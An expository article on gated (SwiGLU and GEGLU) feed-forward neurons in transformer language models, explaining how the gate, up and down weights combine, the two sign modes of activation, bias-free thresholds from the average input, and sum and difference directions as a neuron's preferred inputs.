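# Gated MLP neurons in transformers: how the gate and up weights combine, and what their geometry shows

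## What a gated neuron is

Gated MLP neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward layers in most current open-weight language models. Each neuron has three weight vectors. The neuron takes the dot product of its input with two of them, passes one result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies it by the other. The third vector sets the direction of the output that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Neurons in older language models had only one input vector, and the usual way to interpret a neuron from its weights was to look at where that vector points. This method has to be adapted for gated neurons because they have two input vectors.

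Researchers try to interpret neurons as part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to source code.

### The residual stream and the older neuron

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this in terms that much later work has adopted. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any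 depth the vector equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns it into a score for every possible next token.

A neuron reads from the residual stream by taking the stream's dot product with a weight vector, which is large when the stream points strongly in that vector's direction. It writes to the stream by adding a multiple of another weight vector. Researchers often assume that directions in the stream represent concepts, so a large dot product might mean that the next token is probably a verb. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses this assumption for intuition, but its classification of neurons does not depend on it.

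The residual stream's individual coordinates carry no special meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix connected to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Such a rotation preserves the angles between vectors, which is a good reason to measure angles rather than coordinates. In the hidden layer, however, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the function. This makes individual neurons natural units to study.

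Before a feed-forward layer, the model normalises the stream vector by rescaling it to a standard size. Throughout, x is this rescaled vector.

The older feed-forward layer has two matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. GPT-2 is a typical example, though it uses a smoother function called GELU instead. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes how the smallest GPT-2 expands a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 and then projects it back to 768. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is a neuron. Its reading vector, w_in, is a row of the first matrix, and its writing vector, w_out, is a column of the second. With ReLU, a neuron that receives the input x adds ReLU(w_in · x) · w_out to the stream. One direction, w_in, turns it on, and it writes along one direction, w_out, which it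 can add but never subtract.

### The gated layer

The gated layer has a third matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function σ is either SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), also called Swish, or GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both are close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and dip slightly below zero in between. The layer is called SwiGLU if σ is SiLU and GEGLU (or GeGLU) if σ is GELU.

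For one neuron the equation comes apart into small steps. Let w_g be the neuron's row of W_gate, w_u its row of W_up and w_d its column of W_down. In the notation of Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*:

$$g = w_g\cdot x,\qquad u = w_u\cdot x,\qquad a = \sigma(g)\,u$$

The neuron then adds a·w_d to the residual stream, and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. Here g is the gate value, u is the up value, and a is the activation. Since u can be negative, a can be too, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its down weight w_d.

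Nearly every paper uses its own names for the three matrices. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls them Gate-Proj, Up-Proj and Down-Proj, with "up" for the step into the wider hidden layer and "down" for the step back out. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), which tried these layers in transformers, uses only letters. Gerstner and Schütze write "in" and "out", and a footnote in their later tool paper, *GLUScope* (2026), mentions that other works call these "up" and "down".

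| Vector | Shazeer | Gerstner and Schütze | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate weight, w_g | W | w_gate | W_gate |
| up weight, w_u | V | w_in | W_up |
| down weight, w_d | W₂ | w_out | W_down |

The word "in" can mislead, since the gate weight reads the input just as much as the up weight does.

### Where gating came from

Gated linear units were in use before transformers adopted them. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) built a language model from convolutions, which process a fixed window of preceding words, as an alternative to recurrent networks. Their layer computes (X∗W + b) ⊗ σ(X∗V + c), where ∗ is convolution, ⊗ is entrywise multiplication and σ is the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1. (V is the gate and W the linear half, the reverse of Shazeer's notation.) The sigmoid half is literally a gate, since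 it sets what fraction of the linear half gets through.

They argued that keeping the other half linear makes training easier. Earlier gated layers passed that half through tanh, a squashing function whose slope further shrinks the training signal at every layer. With a linear half, the gate value alone scales one term in the derivative of the product, so an open gate passes the signal back with little loss. In their experiments, the linear version learned faster and reached a lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the tanh version.

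Shazeer put the product into the feed-forward layer of a transformer and tried several functions in place of the sigmoid. He trained versions of T5-base, a 12-layer encoder-decoder model, to fill in missing stretches of web text for 524,288 steps, each with the same number of parameters and amount of computation. The ReLU layer ended at a log-perplexity of 1.677 on held-out text, GEGLU at 1.633 and SwiGLU at 1.636. Replacing ReLU with GELU or Swish without adding a gate did not help (1.679 and 1.683).

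The "bilinear" version multiplies the two readings with no nonlinear function on either. It reached 1.648, about two thirds of the way from ReLU to GEGLU, so most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication rather than the gate's nonlinear function. Each full-length figure comes from a single run, but Shazeer also trained four shorter runs per version, and in those the gap between ReLU and GEGLU (1.997 against 1.942) was several times the spread between runs. The benefit after fine-tuning was noisier. SwiGLU raised the average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 72.76 to 74.56, but the versions hardly differed on the question-answering set SQuAD.

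Shazeer did not explain why gating works and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. We therefore can't yet infer what a gated neuron should look like from why gating works, and have to examine the weights instead.

A fair comparison also had to account for the gated layer's third matrix. With a residual stream of dimension d and a hidden width h, the old layer has 2dh weights and the gated layer has 3dh, so the gated layer must be two thirds as wide to match. Shazeer therefore cut the width from 3,072 neurons to 2,048, which gives both layers 4,718,592 weights (2 × 768 × 3,072 and 3 × 768 × 2,048).

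### Which models use it

SwiGLU is more common than GEGLU. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted it after Shazeer's paper, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Gerstner and Schütze examined twelve models, of which ten, from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi families, use SwiGLU and two, both Gemma 2 models, use GEGLU. The dense Qwen3 models also use SwiGLU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

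Models released in 2026 appear to continue using both SiLU and GELU gates. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next trained stably without "SwiGLU-clip", which implies that the model has SwiGLU layers. A Gemma 4 configuration file on Hugging Face lists GELU, as in earlier Gemma models. It also lists a stream of 5,376 dimensions and a feed-forward width of 21,504, which is four times as large. The reduction to two-thirds width in Shazeer's experiment is therefore not part of the definition of a gated layer.

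In a mixture of experts, a newer design, many small feed-forward blocks replace one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) reproduces a June 2026 ranking by human raters in which all seven open models listed above Gemma 4 31B are of this type. A gated neuron inside an expert still has its three vectors, but it computes nothing on tokens that the router sends elsewhere, and you can't tell from those vectors which tokens these are.

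The second is a wider residual stream. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps four parallel branches of the stream, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a related scheme. With this design, each layer's input x is a weighted mix of the branches instead of a rescaled copy of one stream. It is still a vector of dimension d, so the layer's inner design does not change.

### Terms for what a neuron responds to

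Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a cosine of 0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

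A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, say a programming keyword and the names of rivers. No single label fits such a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call polysemanticity the standard obstacle to direct analysis of MLPs.

Superposition is the usual explanation for why one neuron takes part in several features. A model may need to represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions. It can do this by giving features overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them. Each feature then corresponds to a combination of several neurons. Gerstner and Schütze trace this argument to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

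A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. Researchers train it to rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They hope each entry on the list, called a feature, will represent one thing. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the sum.

A transcoder has the same parts, but it learns to imitate an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again with only a few features active at a time, so that researchers can study it in place of the layer. Its encoder and decoder vectors are in the same spaces as a neuron's reading and writing vectors, so they can be compared directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this and found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, which is one reason to take neurons seriously again.

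### Why read the weights

The most common way to study a neuron is to run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages where the neuron responds most. This takes computation and storage, and it only shows how the neuron responds to inputs that appear in that text. For *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts with a little over 20 million tokens and kept up to 16 top examples per list. A sample like that might not contain any examples of a rare construction that a neuron responds to.

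Analyzing a neuron's weights requires no text. It covers every neuron equally, including those that seldom respond, and the dot products and sums take so little compute that Gerstner and Schütze could classify the neurons of all twelve of their models. The weights also show both what a neuron reads and what it writes, whereas top examples mainly show what it reads. However, the weights determine only what a neuron would do with a given x, not which x the model actually produces or how often, so an interpretation based on weights is a prediction that still needs to be tested on text.

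To analyze a single neuron, one first computes its activation and sorts it by sign, because a neuron that both adds and subtracts its down weight in effect does two things. One can then reduce the gate and up weights to a single input direction for each sign, and measure the angles between the gate, up and down weights to see whether the neuron reinforces what it reads, removes it or writes something else. Naming the neuron and checking the name on text is worthwhile only after these steps. Transcoder features then provide an external comparison, followed by the cases where a single neuron is the wrong unit to analyze.

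## Computing a neuron's activation and sorting it by sign

A gated neuron's activation a = σ(g)·u depends on the input only through the gate value g and the up value u. Each can be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations. In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the neuron has gate weight (1, 0) and up weight (0, 1), so the input's first coordinate is the gate value and its second is the up value. With SiLU as σ, the input (3, 2) gives SiLU(3) = 3/(1 + e^(−3)) ≈ 2.86, and multiplying by the up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7. The neuron then adds about 5.7 times its down weight to the stream.

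| Gate value | Up value | Activation with SiLU | Activation with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −6.0 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | 0.32 |

With the gate at 3, changing the sign of the up value changes only the sign of the activation. With the gate at −1, the activation under SiLU is about a tenth as large, and its sign is opposite to the up value's because SiLU(−1) ≈ −0.27 is negative.

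### Two strong modes

SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 at z ≈ −1.28. Its slope is zero only where z = −(1 + e^z), and at that point the function equals −e^z. GELU's minimum is shallower, at about −0.17. When the gate value is negative, a SwiGLU neuron's activation is therefore at most 0.28 times its up value in magnitude, and the up value would have to exceed 20 in magnitude to match the 5.7 in the table. SiLU has no upper bound for positive gate values. A large activation thus needs a positive gate value unless the up value is very large, and when the gate value is positive, the activation has the same sign as the up value.

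This gives one neuron two strong modes. It adds its down weight to the output when the up value is positive and subtracts it when the up value is negative. If the down weight raises the score of the word "Tuesday", the neuron promotes "Tuesday" in the first mode and suppresses it in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every neuron as two features, one per sign, each with its own preferred input direction (up plus gate, or up minus gate).

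It is tempting to think of the two modes as responses to opposite inputs, but they aren't. The opposite of (3, 2) is (−3, −2), and its activation is about 0.28, which is small and still positive. Both SiLU and GELU satisfy the identity

$$\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z,$$

and it follows that the activations at x and at −x always add up to g·u. In the example, 5.72 + 0.28 = 6. A bilinear neuron, which has no nonlinear function, would have an activation of 6 at both inputs. The gate's nonlinearity breaks this tie, and the input with the positive gate value gets nearly all of the response.

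Activations with a negative gate are weak but not always negligible. SiLU is lowest at −1.28 and rises back towards zero below that, so its output is larger in magnitude at a gate value of −1 than at −5. Gerstner and Schütze call such values "weakly negative", and they found neurons for which the usual shortcut of treating SiLU as a ReLU is misleading. GLUScope therefore ranks text examples separately within each of the four sign combinations. In neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B, for example, Gerstner and Schütze recorded activations as large as 3.48 and −5.12 with a positive gate but at most 1.58 with both values negative, so a single ranking by size would have missed the last group entirely.

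### How activations are distributed

Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the activations of neuron 4865 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The histogram has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. A mixture of Laplace distributions, which have a pointed peak and long tails, fits it better than a Gaussian. A second plot shows the neuron's gate values against its up values. Most activations have a positive gate value, and among these, positive and negative up values are equally common. They describe the same pattern for neurons in general, with the two strong modes occurring about equally often.

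The shape of the histogram is weak evidence that the tails mean anything. The product of two independent, normally distributed numbers already has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off roughly exponentially, much like a Laplace distribution, so multiplication alone would produce such a histogram even in a neuron that did nothing useful. Pruning gives better evidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the largest activations in each layer, passed the result through a trained linear map, and found that the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. Without the trained map, the pruned version of Gemma 3 4B did badly, so the tails are not sufficient on their own.

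The two modes are also unbalanced in some neurons. The OLMo neuron had a positive gate value and a negative up value on 67.7% of tokens.

In Qwen 3, an activation must be about ten times larger in the late layers than in the early ones to rank among the top few dozen. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this growth to Qwen 3's lack of a normalisation step after the feed-forward layer, a step that Gemma 3 has. They therefore keep a fixed number of activations per token (32, 64 or 128) instead of everything above a fixed size. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, so 64 is about 0.6% of them.

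### Which changes to the weights make no difference

Some differences between neurons' activations are accidents of how the weights happen to represent the function. Multiply the up weight by any nonzero number c and divide the down weight by c, and the neuron's contribution to the stream stays the same:

$$\sigma(w_g\cdot x)\,(c\,w_u\cdot x)\,\frac{w_d}{c}=\sigma(w_g\cdot x)\,(w_u\cdot x)\,w_d$$

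The c cancels for every input, so no test of the model's behavior could detect the change. But the neuron's activations are multiplied by c, so they all double if c = 2 and change sign if c = −1.

An activation of 5 in one neuron and 3 in another therefore can't be compared until one multiplies each by the length of its neuron's down weight, because the product |a|·‖w_d‖ does not depend on c. Shabalin and Piotrowski rank neurons by |a| alone, so which neurons they prune depends partly on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the model's output. Trained neurons may have down weights of similar enough length for this to matter little, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that.

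The case c = −1 makes the label "positive" a convention. A neuron that activates positively before verbs and has a down weight pointing towards "the" is the same neuron as one that activates negatively before verbs and has a down weight pointing away from "the". Knowing what a mode does therefore requires both the sign of the activation and the direction of the down weight. Gerstner and Schütze rely on this when they sort neurons by the angles between their weights. The sign of the cosine between up and down weights is informative because both vectors flip together, but the sign of the cosine between gate and down weights is not.

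The gate weight can't be rescaled freely in this way. Doubling it changes SiLU(3) ≈ 2.86 to SiLU(6) ≈ 5.99, which is slightly more than double, but it changes SiLU(−1) ≈ −0.27 to SiLU(−2) ≈ −0.24, which is closer to zero. No rescaling of the other two weights could undo both changes.

Flipping the gate weight's sign is even more drastic. By the identity above, it turns the activation a into a − g·u, so an activation of 5.72 becomes −0.28. In *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, Mijoski and Karbevski (2026) note that flipping the sign of a reading vector in an older, ungated ReLU or GELU layer also changes the function that the layer computes.

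With a plain ReLU as the gate's function, the length of the gate weight would be free too, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c. Mijoski and Karbevski note that such a neuron is homogeneous of degree 2, so doubling the input multiplies the output by four. SwiGLU and GEGLU neurons lack this property, so the length of their gate weight matters. SiLU(z) and GELU(z) are both approximately z/2 near zero, so a neuron with a very short gate weight computes roughly half the product of its two readings and barely distinguishes x from −x. With a very long gate weight, most gate values are large in magnitude, so the neuron behaves as if it had a ReLU gate that switches abruptly at zero.

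### How a gate without a bias gets a threshold

In older layers, a bias (a learned constant added to the dot product) could move the switching point away from zero, so that a neuron stayed off until its input was strong enough. LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral have no biases in their feed-forward layers, so their gates switch at zero. If a gate's inputs varied symmetrically around zero, the gate would be open half the time, whatever its weights.

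The inputs to a layer do not average to zero, however, and a gate weight can use their average as a substitute for the bias. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, presents evidence that trained models do this. Write x̄ for the average of the layer's input x over a large body of text. The gate value then splits into two parts:

$$g = w_g\cdot x = \underbrace{w_g\cdot\bar x}_{\text{resting value}} + \underbrace{w_g\cdot(x-\bar x)}_{\text{deviation}}$$

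The resting value is the same for every token. If it is −1.5, the gate opens only when the deviation exceeds 1.5, as it would with a bias of −1.5 and inputs centred on zero. The split is simple algebra and holds for any network, trained or not. We need evidence to show that training makes the resting values negative, and that changing the average component changes which neurons fire.

Tuomi did most of the work on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Phi-2 has the older, ungated kind of neuron, with a GELU and a bias, but Tuomi uses "gate" for the nonlinear part of any neuron. Phi-2 is useful because its neurons have a real bias to compare with the resting coupling, w·x̄, where w is the neuron's reading vector. For comparison, Tuomi also ran each test on a "twin", a model with the same architecture and random weights.

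In a sample of 400 Phi-2 neurons, the median neuron was on at 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% in the twin. The coupling to the average input accounts for nearly all of this inhibition. At layers 6, 10, 14 and 22, the median coupling is between −1.5 and −1.1, while the median bias is about −0.02, and the coupling outweighs the bias in more than 99.9% of neurons. In the twin, resting values are scattered evenly around zero.

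Only a small part of a neuron's reading vector sets its threshold. In the typical Phi-2 neuron, the component along the average input has 7 to 12% of the vector's length, or about 1% of its squared length. The rest can determine what the neuron detects. If gated models are similar, a neuron's resting value has little effect on the angles between its weight vectors.

Tuomi warns that it is "near-tautological" for the rank correlation across neurons between a neuron's resting value and how often it is on to be about 0.95. The resting value is the average of a neuron's values before the nonlinearity, and the on-rate is the share of those same values above zero. Lowering the average of almost any distribution leaves less of it above zero. When Tuomi shuffled the resting values among the neurons, so that each kept its own spread but received another's average, the correlation was still 0.87 to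 0.93. When the random twin was given offsets drawn from the trained model, its correlation was 0.984, higher than the trained model's.

Tuomi argues that this objection doesn't apply to a different comparison, in which replacing x̄ with a random vector of the same length lowers the correlation to a median of 0.06 to 0.09. This seems less decisive than Tuomi suggests, since a random vector does not give the neuron's average value and there was little reason to expect it to predict the on-rate. The length of the reading vector alone also predicts the on-rate, with a correlation of about −0.89. The sign and size of the resting values are better evidence than any of these correlations, and the interventions are better evidence still.

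### Changing the average component

In the main intervention, Tuomi scaled the part of the stream that lies along its average direction. With s for the stream before normalisation and m̂ for the unit vector along its average, the change is

$$s' = s + (\alpha-1)(s\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m$$

An α of 0 removes this component, 1 leaves the stream unchanged, and 2 doubles the component. If the component keeps neurons off, removing it should turn many of them on, and doubling it should turn a few more off. As a control, Tuomi subtracted a component of the same size along a random direction. The results below are medians over 39 documents for layer 10 of Phi-2. The last column gives the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions, which is zero if they are identical.

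| Change to the stream | Change in share of activations above 0.5 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| removed (α = 0) | +0.086 | 0.519 |
| halved (α = 0.5) | +0.023 | 0.040 |
| unchanged (α = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| raised by half (α = 1.5) | −0.007 | 0.018 |
| doubled (α = 2) | −0.009 | 0.060 |
| same amount removed along a random direction | +0.0015 | 0.022 |

The share of activations above 0.5 at this layer is normally 0.0105, so removal multiplies it by about nine. Doubling has a small effect because few neurons are already on. Layers 6 and 14 behaved the same way. Removal had 23 to 59 times the effect of the random control across the three layers, and the twin hardly responded.

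Another possible explanation is that normalisation turns the neurons on, because removing a large component shortens the stream vector and normalisation then stretches what is left. To test this, Tuomi moved the component onto a different direction at layer 10 instead of deleting it, which keeps the vector's length roughly the same. Moving it onto a random direction increased firing almost as much as deletion did (+0.078 against +0.085), but moving it onto layer 18's average direction, which has a cosine of 0.94 with layer 10's, barely increased it (+0.003). The neurons therefore depend on this particular direction, and stretching is not the main cause.

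### Gated models and the OPT exception

The most direct evidence for gated neurons comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a SwiGLU model. Its gates have no bias, so the resting value is their entire threshold. The median resting values are negative at all four layers Tuomi sampled, from −0.37 to −4.14, and at the shallowest of these layers the gates were positive at only 0.4% of positions. Tuomi repeated the scaling experiment at layer 9 with 29 documents. Removing the average component raised the share of positive gates by 30 percentage points, and doubling it lowered the share by 8 points. The response was monotone over 15 values of α. The random-direction control changed the share by 0.01 percentage points.

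The effect varies a lot between models. TinyLlama-1.1B, another SwiGLU model, has median resting values of −0.07 to −0.21, so its gates are also biased towards staying shut, but far less strongly than Qwen's.

Tuomi computed resting values in eight models besides Phi-2, including these two, and found the same pattern of negative values in six. The two exceptions were both OPT models. They also build up an average component that would hold neurons off, but the bias in the normalisation step before the feed-forward layer almost exactly cancels it. Each effect has a typical size of 0.5 to 0.6, and together they leave about 0.006. The OPT models were the only ones in the scan that use ReLU, so the cause might be the ReLU or something else about how Meta trained that family.

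Several of the tests cover only Phi-2, including moving the component onto another direction, substituting a random vector in the correlation, and removing the component from many layers at once. The scaling experiment covers Phi-2, Pythia-1.4B (also ungated) and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The evidence for gated neurons therefore consists of negative resting values in a few small models and an intervention at one layer of one of them. This is enough to take the mechanism seriously, but not to assume that a given neuron in Gemma or Llama has a strongly negative resting value. Computing w_g·x̄ would check this, using a modest sample of text and one dot product.

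### Where the average comes from, and when it changes

A threshold of this kind depends on a stable average. In Phi-2, the residual stream grows about fivefold between layers 2 and 28, but normalisation divides out the growth, and the length of the average, x̄, stays between 6.6 and 10.1. Attention and feed-forward layers throughout the network each add a small amount to the average in roughly the same direction. Biases supply 41 to 47% of the average in Phi-2. Qwen2.5-1.5B, TinyLlama and SmolLM2 have no biases in their normalisation steps or layer outputs, so their whole average comes from what their layers compute.

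Models seem to do this even when they have biases available. Tuomi followed Pythia-410M, which has biases, through its public training checkpoints. The typical bias stayed below 0.04 throughout, while the typical coupling to the average input reached 0.84 to 0.95 by step 4,000. Thresholds of the same kind also formed in a smaller model that Tuomi trained with attention disabled, even though it could see only the current token. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

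The average also depends on the kind of text. In Phi-2, the average input on one sample of prose has a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the average on other prose, but only 0.76 to 0.84 with the average on code, so a resting value computed from news articles may be somewhat inaccurate for a neuron that responds to Python. For a single token repeated over and over, the cosine is close to zero. On such input, the normalisation step divides by a much larger number than usual, the average component nearly vanishes, and the share of positions where neurons are on at layer 24 rises from 9% to 79%. The thresholds return to normal within a few tokens once ordinary text resumes.

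Negative resting values seem to conflict with Shabalin and Piotrowski's remark that negative gate values are uncommon in most neurons. The remark comes in a discussion of strong activations, where negative gates are bound to be rare because SiLU and GELU never go far below zero. If it refers to all tokens, the Gemma 3 neurons they studied must differ from those in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Tuomi found gates that are mostly shut. Tuomi did not test a Gemma model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not report resting values, so their results don't show whether the remark applies to all tokens or only to strong activations.

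The balance between the two strong modes fits Tuomi's account more easily. If the average up value, w_u·x̄, were far from zero, one sign of activation would dominate. Tuomi reports, from a separate analysis of gated layers, that the coupling to the average input is in the gate weight. The up value can then vary around zero and take either sign, while the gate's resting value determines how strong an input must be for the neuron to respond.

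## Reducing the gate and up weights to one direction per sign

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a gated neuron's two preferred input directions its "effective encoders". They use the up weights plus the gate weights (w_u + w_g) for positive activations and the up weights minus the gate weights (w_u − w_g) for negative ones. This approximation works when the gate value is large and the up value has a similar magnitude, and its accuracy also depends on the lengths of the two weight vectors.

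### The gradient at a strong activation

The gradient of the activation is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activation fastest. For an ungated neuron, it always lies along the reading vector. For a gated neuron, the product rule gives

$$\nabla a = \sigma'(g)\,u\,w_g + \sigma(g)\,w_u,$$

where σ′ is the slope of the gate's function. This formula is exact for every input. The up value determines how much the gate weight counts, and the gate value determines how much the up weight counts. If the up value is 5 and the gate is open, for example, raising the gate value by 0.1 adds about 0.5 to the activation.

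When g is large and positive, SiLU and GELU are both nearly straight lines with slope 1, so σ(g) ≈ g and σ′(g) ≈ 1:

$$\nabla a \approx u\,w_g + g\,w_u$$

If u is close to g, this is roughly g(w_u + w_g), which points along up plus gate. If u is close to −g, it is roughly g(w_u − w_g), which points along up minus gate.

The table shows the exact gradient for a SwiGLU neuron whose gate and up weights are perpendicular and have length 1.

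| Gate value | Up value | Coefficient of w_g | Coefficient of w_u | Cosine with up plus gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.26 | 2.86 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.09 | 2.86 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 2.86 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.78 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.71 |

With both values at 3, the rule is almost exact. With an up value of only 0.5, the gradient has a cosine of 0.98 with the up weight alone, so up plus gate is a poor description of it. In the large-gate approximation, the cosine depends only on the ratio r = u/g:

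$$\cos = \frac{1+r}{\sqrt{2(1+r^2)}}$$

This is 0.95 if one value is twice the other and 0.89 if it is three times the other.

The gradient points towards higher activations, which for an activation of −9 means towards zero. If the weights are again perpendicular, an input along w_u − w_g has a negative gate value, so the gate is nearly shut and the neuron hardly responds. Inputs in the opposite direction, w_g − w_u, make the activation strongly negative because the gate value is positive and the up value is negative. The rule therefore finds the right line, but a search for text that triggers the negative mode should look for inputs along w_g − w_u.

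### When the two values are of similar size

A simple model suggests that strong activations rarely come from a large gate value and a small up value. If they often did, the rule would be of little use. Suppose g and u are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A product of 9 could come from 3 and 3 or from 9 and 1, but the second combination is rarer by a factor of about e³² because a value of 9 is so extreme.

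In this model, the rule becomes more accurate as activations get stronger. When the product is 1, the larger value is less than about 2.4 times the smaller in about two thirds of cases, and the gradient then has a cosine of at least about 0.92 with the sum. When the product is 9, the larger value is less than 1.4 times the smaller in about two thirds of cases, and the cosine is then at least 0.98.

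The negative resting values that Tuomi found do not change this result much. If the gate value varies around −1.5 instead of 0, the most likely way to get a product of 9 is a gate value of about 2.7 and an up value of about 3.4, which gives a cosine of 0.99.

Real inputs are not independent normal numbers, so the prediction needs checking in a trained model. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B and averaged each neuron's encoder direction over its strong activations. The averages cluster around up plus gate and up minus gate, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the match with the prediction as rough.

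The gradient always lies in the plane of the gate and up weights, so this check tests whether the gate and up values are of similar size when a neuron responds strongly. On average, they appear to be. But a neuron whose gradient pointed near the gate weight on half of its tokens and near the up weight on the other half would also have an average near the sum. The sample covers about 1% of the neurons in three layers of one GEGLU model, so it gives the rule some support but doesn't show that the rule holds for every neuron or in SwiGLU models.

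### The activation as a difference of two squares

The same pair of directions comes out of simple algebra. When the gate value is large, the activation is approximately g·u, and

$$g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\big].$$

Since g + u = (w_g + w_u)·x, the first square measures how much of the input lies along the sum of the gate and up weights. The second measures how much lies along their difference. Inputs along the sum raise the activation, and inputs along the difference lower it.

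This way of writing the product isn't unique, however. For any nonzero number t,

$$g\,u = \tfrac14\Big[\big(tg+\tfrac{u}{t}\big)^2-\big(tg-\tfrac{u}{t}\big)^2\Big],$$

so t·w_g + w_u/t and t·w_g − w_u/t would do equally well as a pair of directions. We need some reason to prefer one pair. The natural choice is the pair that is perpendicular, because the two squares then measure separate parts of the input. The two vectors are perpendicular when t·w_g and w_u/t have the same length. That makes them the sum and difference of the *unit-length* gate and up weights, up to an overall factor.

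These are also the eigenvectors of the quadratic form. One can write g·u as xᵀSx, where S is the symmetric matrix

$$S=\tfrac12\big(w_g w_u^{\top}+w_u w_g^{\top}\big).$$

An eigenvector of S is a direction that S only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Let ĝ and û be the gate and up weights scaled to length 1, let c be the cosine between them, and let N = ‖w_g‖‖w_u‖ be the product of their original lengths. Multiplying out gives

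$$S(\hat u+\hat g)=\frac{N(c+1)}{2}(\hat u+\hat g),\qquad S(\hat u-\hat g)=\frac{N(c-1)}{2}(\hat u-\hat g).$$

The other eigenvalues are all zero, since an input perpendicular to both weights has no effect on the neuron. With p and m for the unit vectors along û + ĝ and û − ĝ, the activation is

$$a\approx\frac{N(1+c)}{2}(p\cdot x)^2-\frac{N(1-c)}{2}(m\cdot x)^2.$$

Among inputs of a given length with an open gate, the one along p therefore produces the highest activation and the one along −m produces the lowest. This is a stronger reason to call these directions the neuron's preferred inputs than the gradient provides, since the gradient describes only small changes around one input.

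| Cosine c between gate and up | Eigenvalue along the sum | Eigenvalue along the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | N/2 | −N/2 |
| 0.5 | 3N/4 | −N/4 |
| 1 | N | 0 |

If the two weights are perpendicular, the positive and negative modes are equally strong. If they have a cosine of 0.5, the positive mode can be three times as strong as the negative one for inputs of the same length. A cosine of −0.5 reverses this.

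The formula also shows that keeping only one direction per sign overestimates the size of the activation when the gate and up values differ in magnitude. In the earlier example with perpendicular unit weights, a gate value of 3 and an up value of 0.5, the sum direction alone predicts an activation of ½ × 6.125 ≈ 3.1. Subtracting the difference term, ½ × 3.125 ≈ 1.6, gives the actual product of 1.5. When both values are 3, the difference term is zero, so the sum direction alone is enough.

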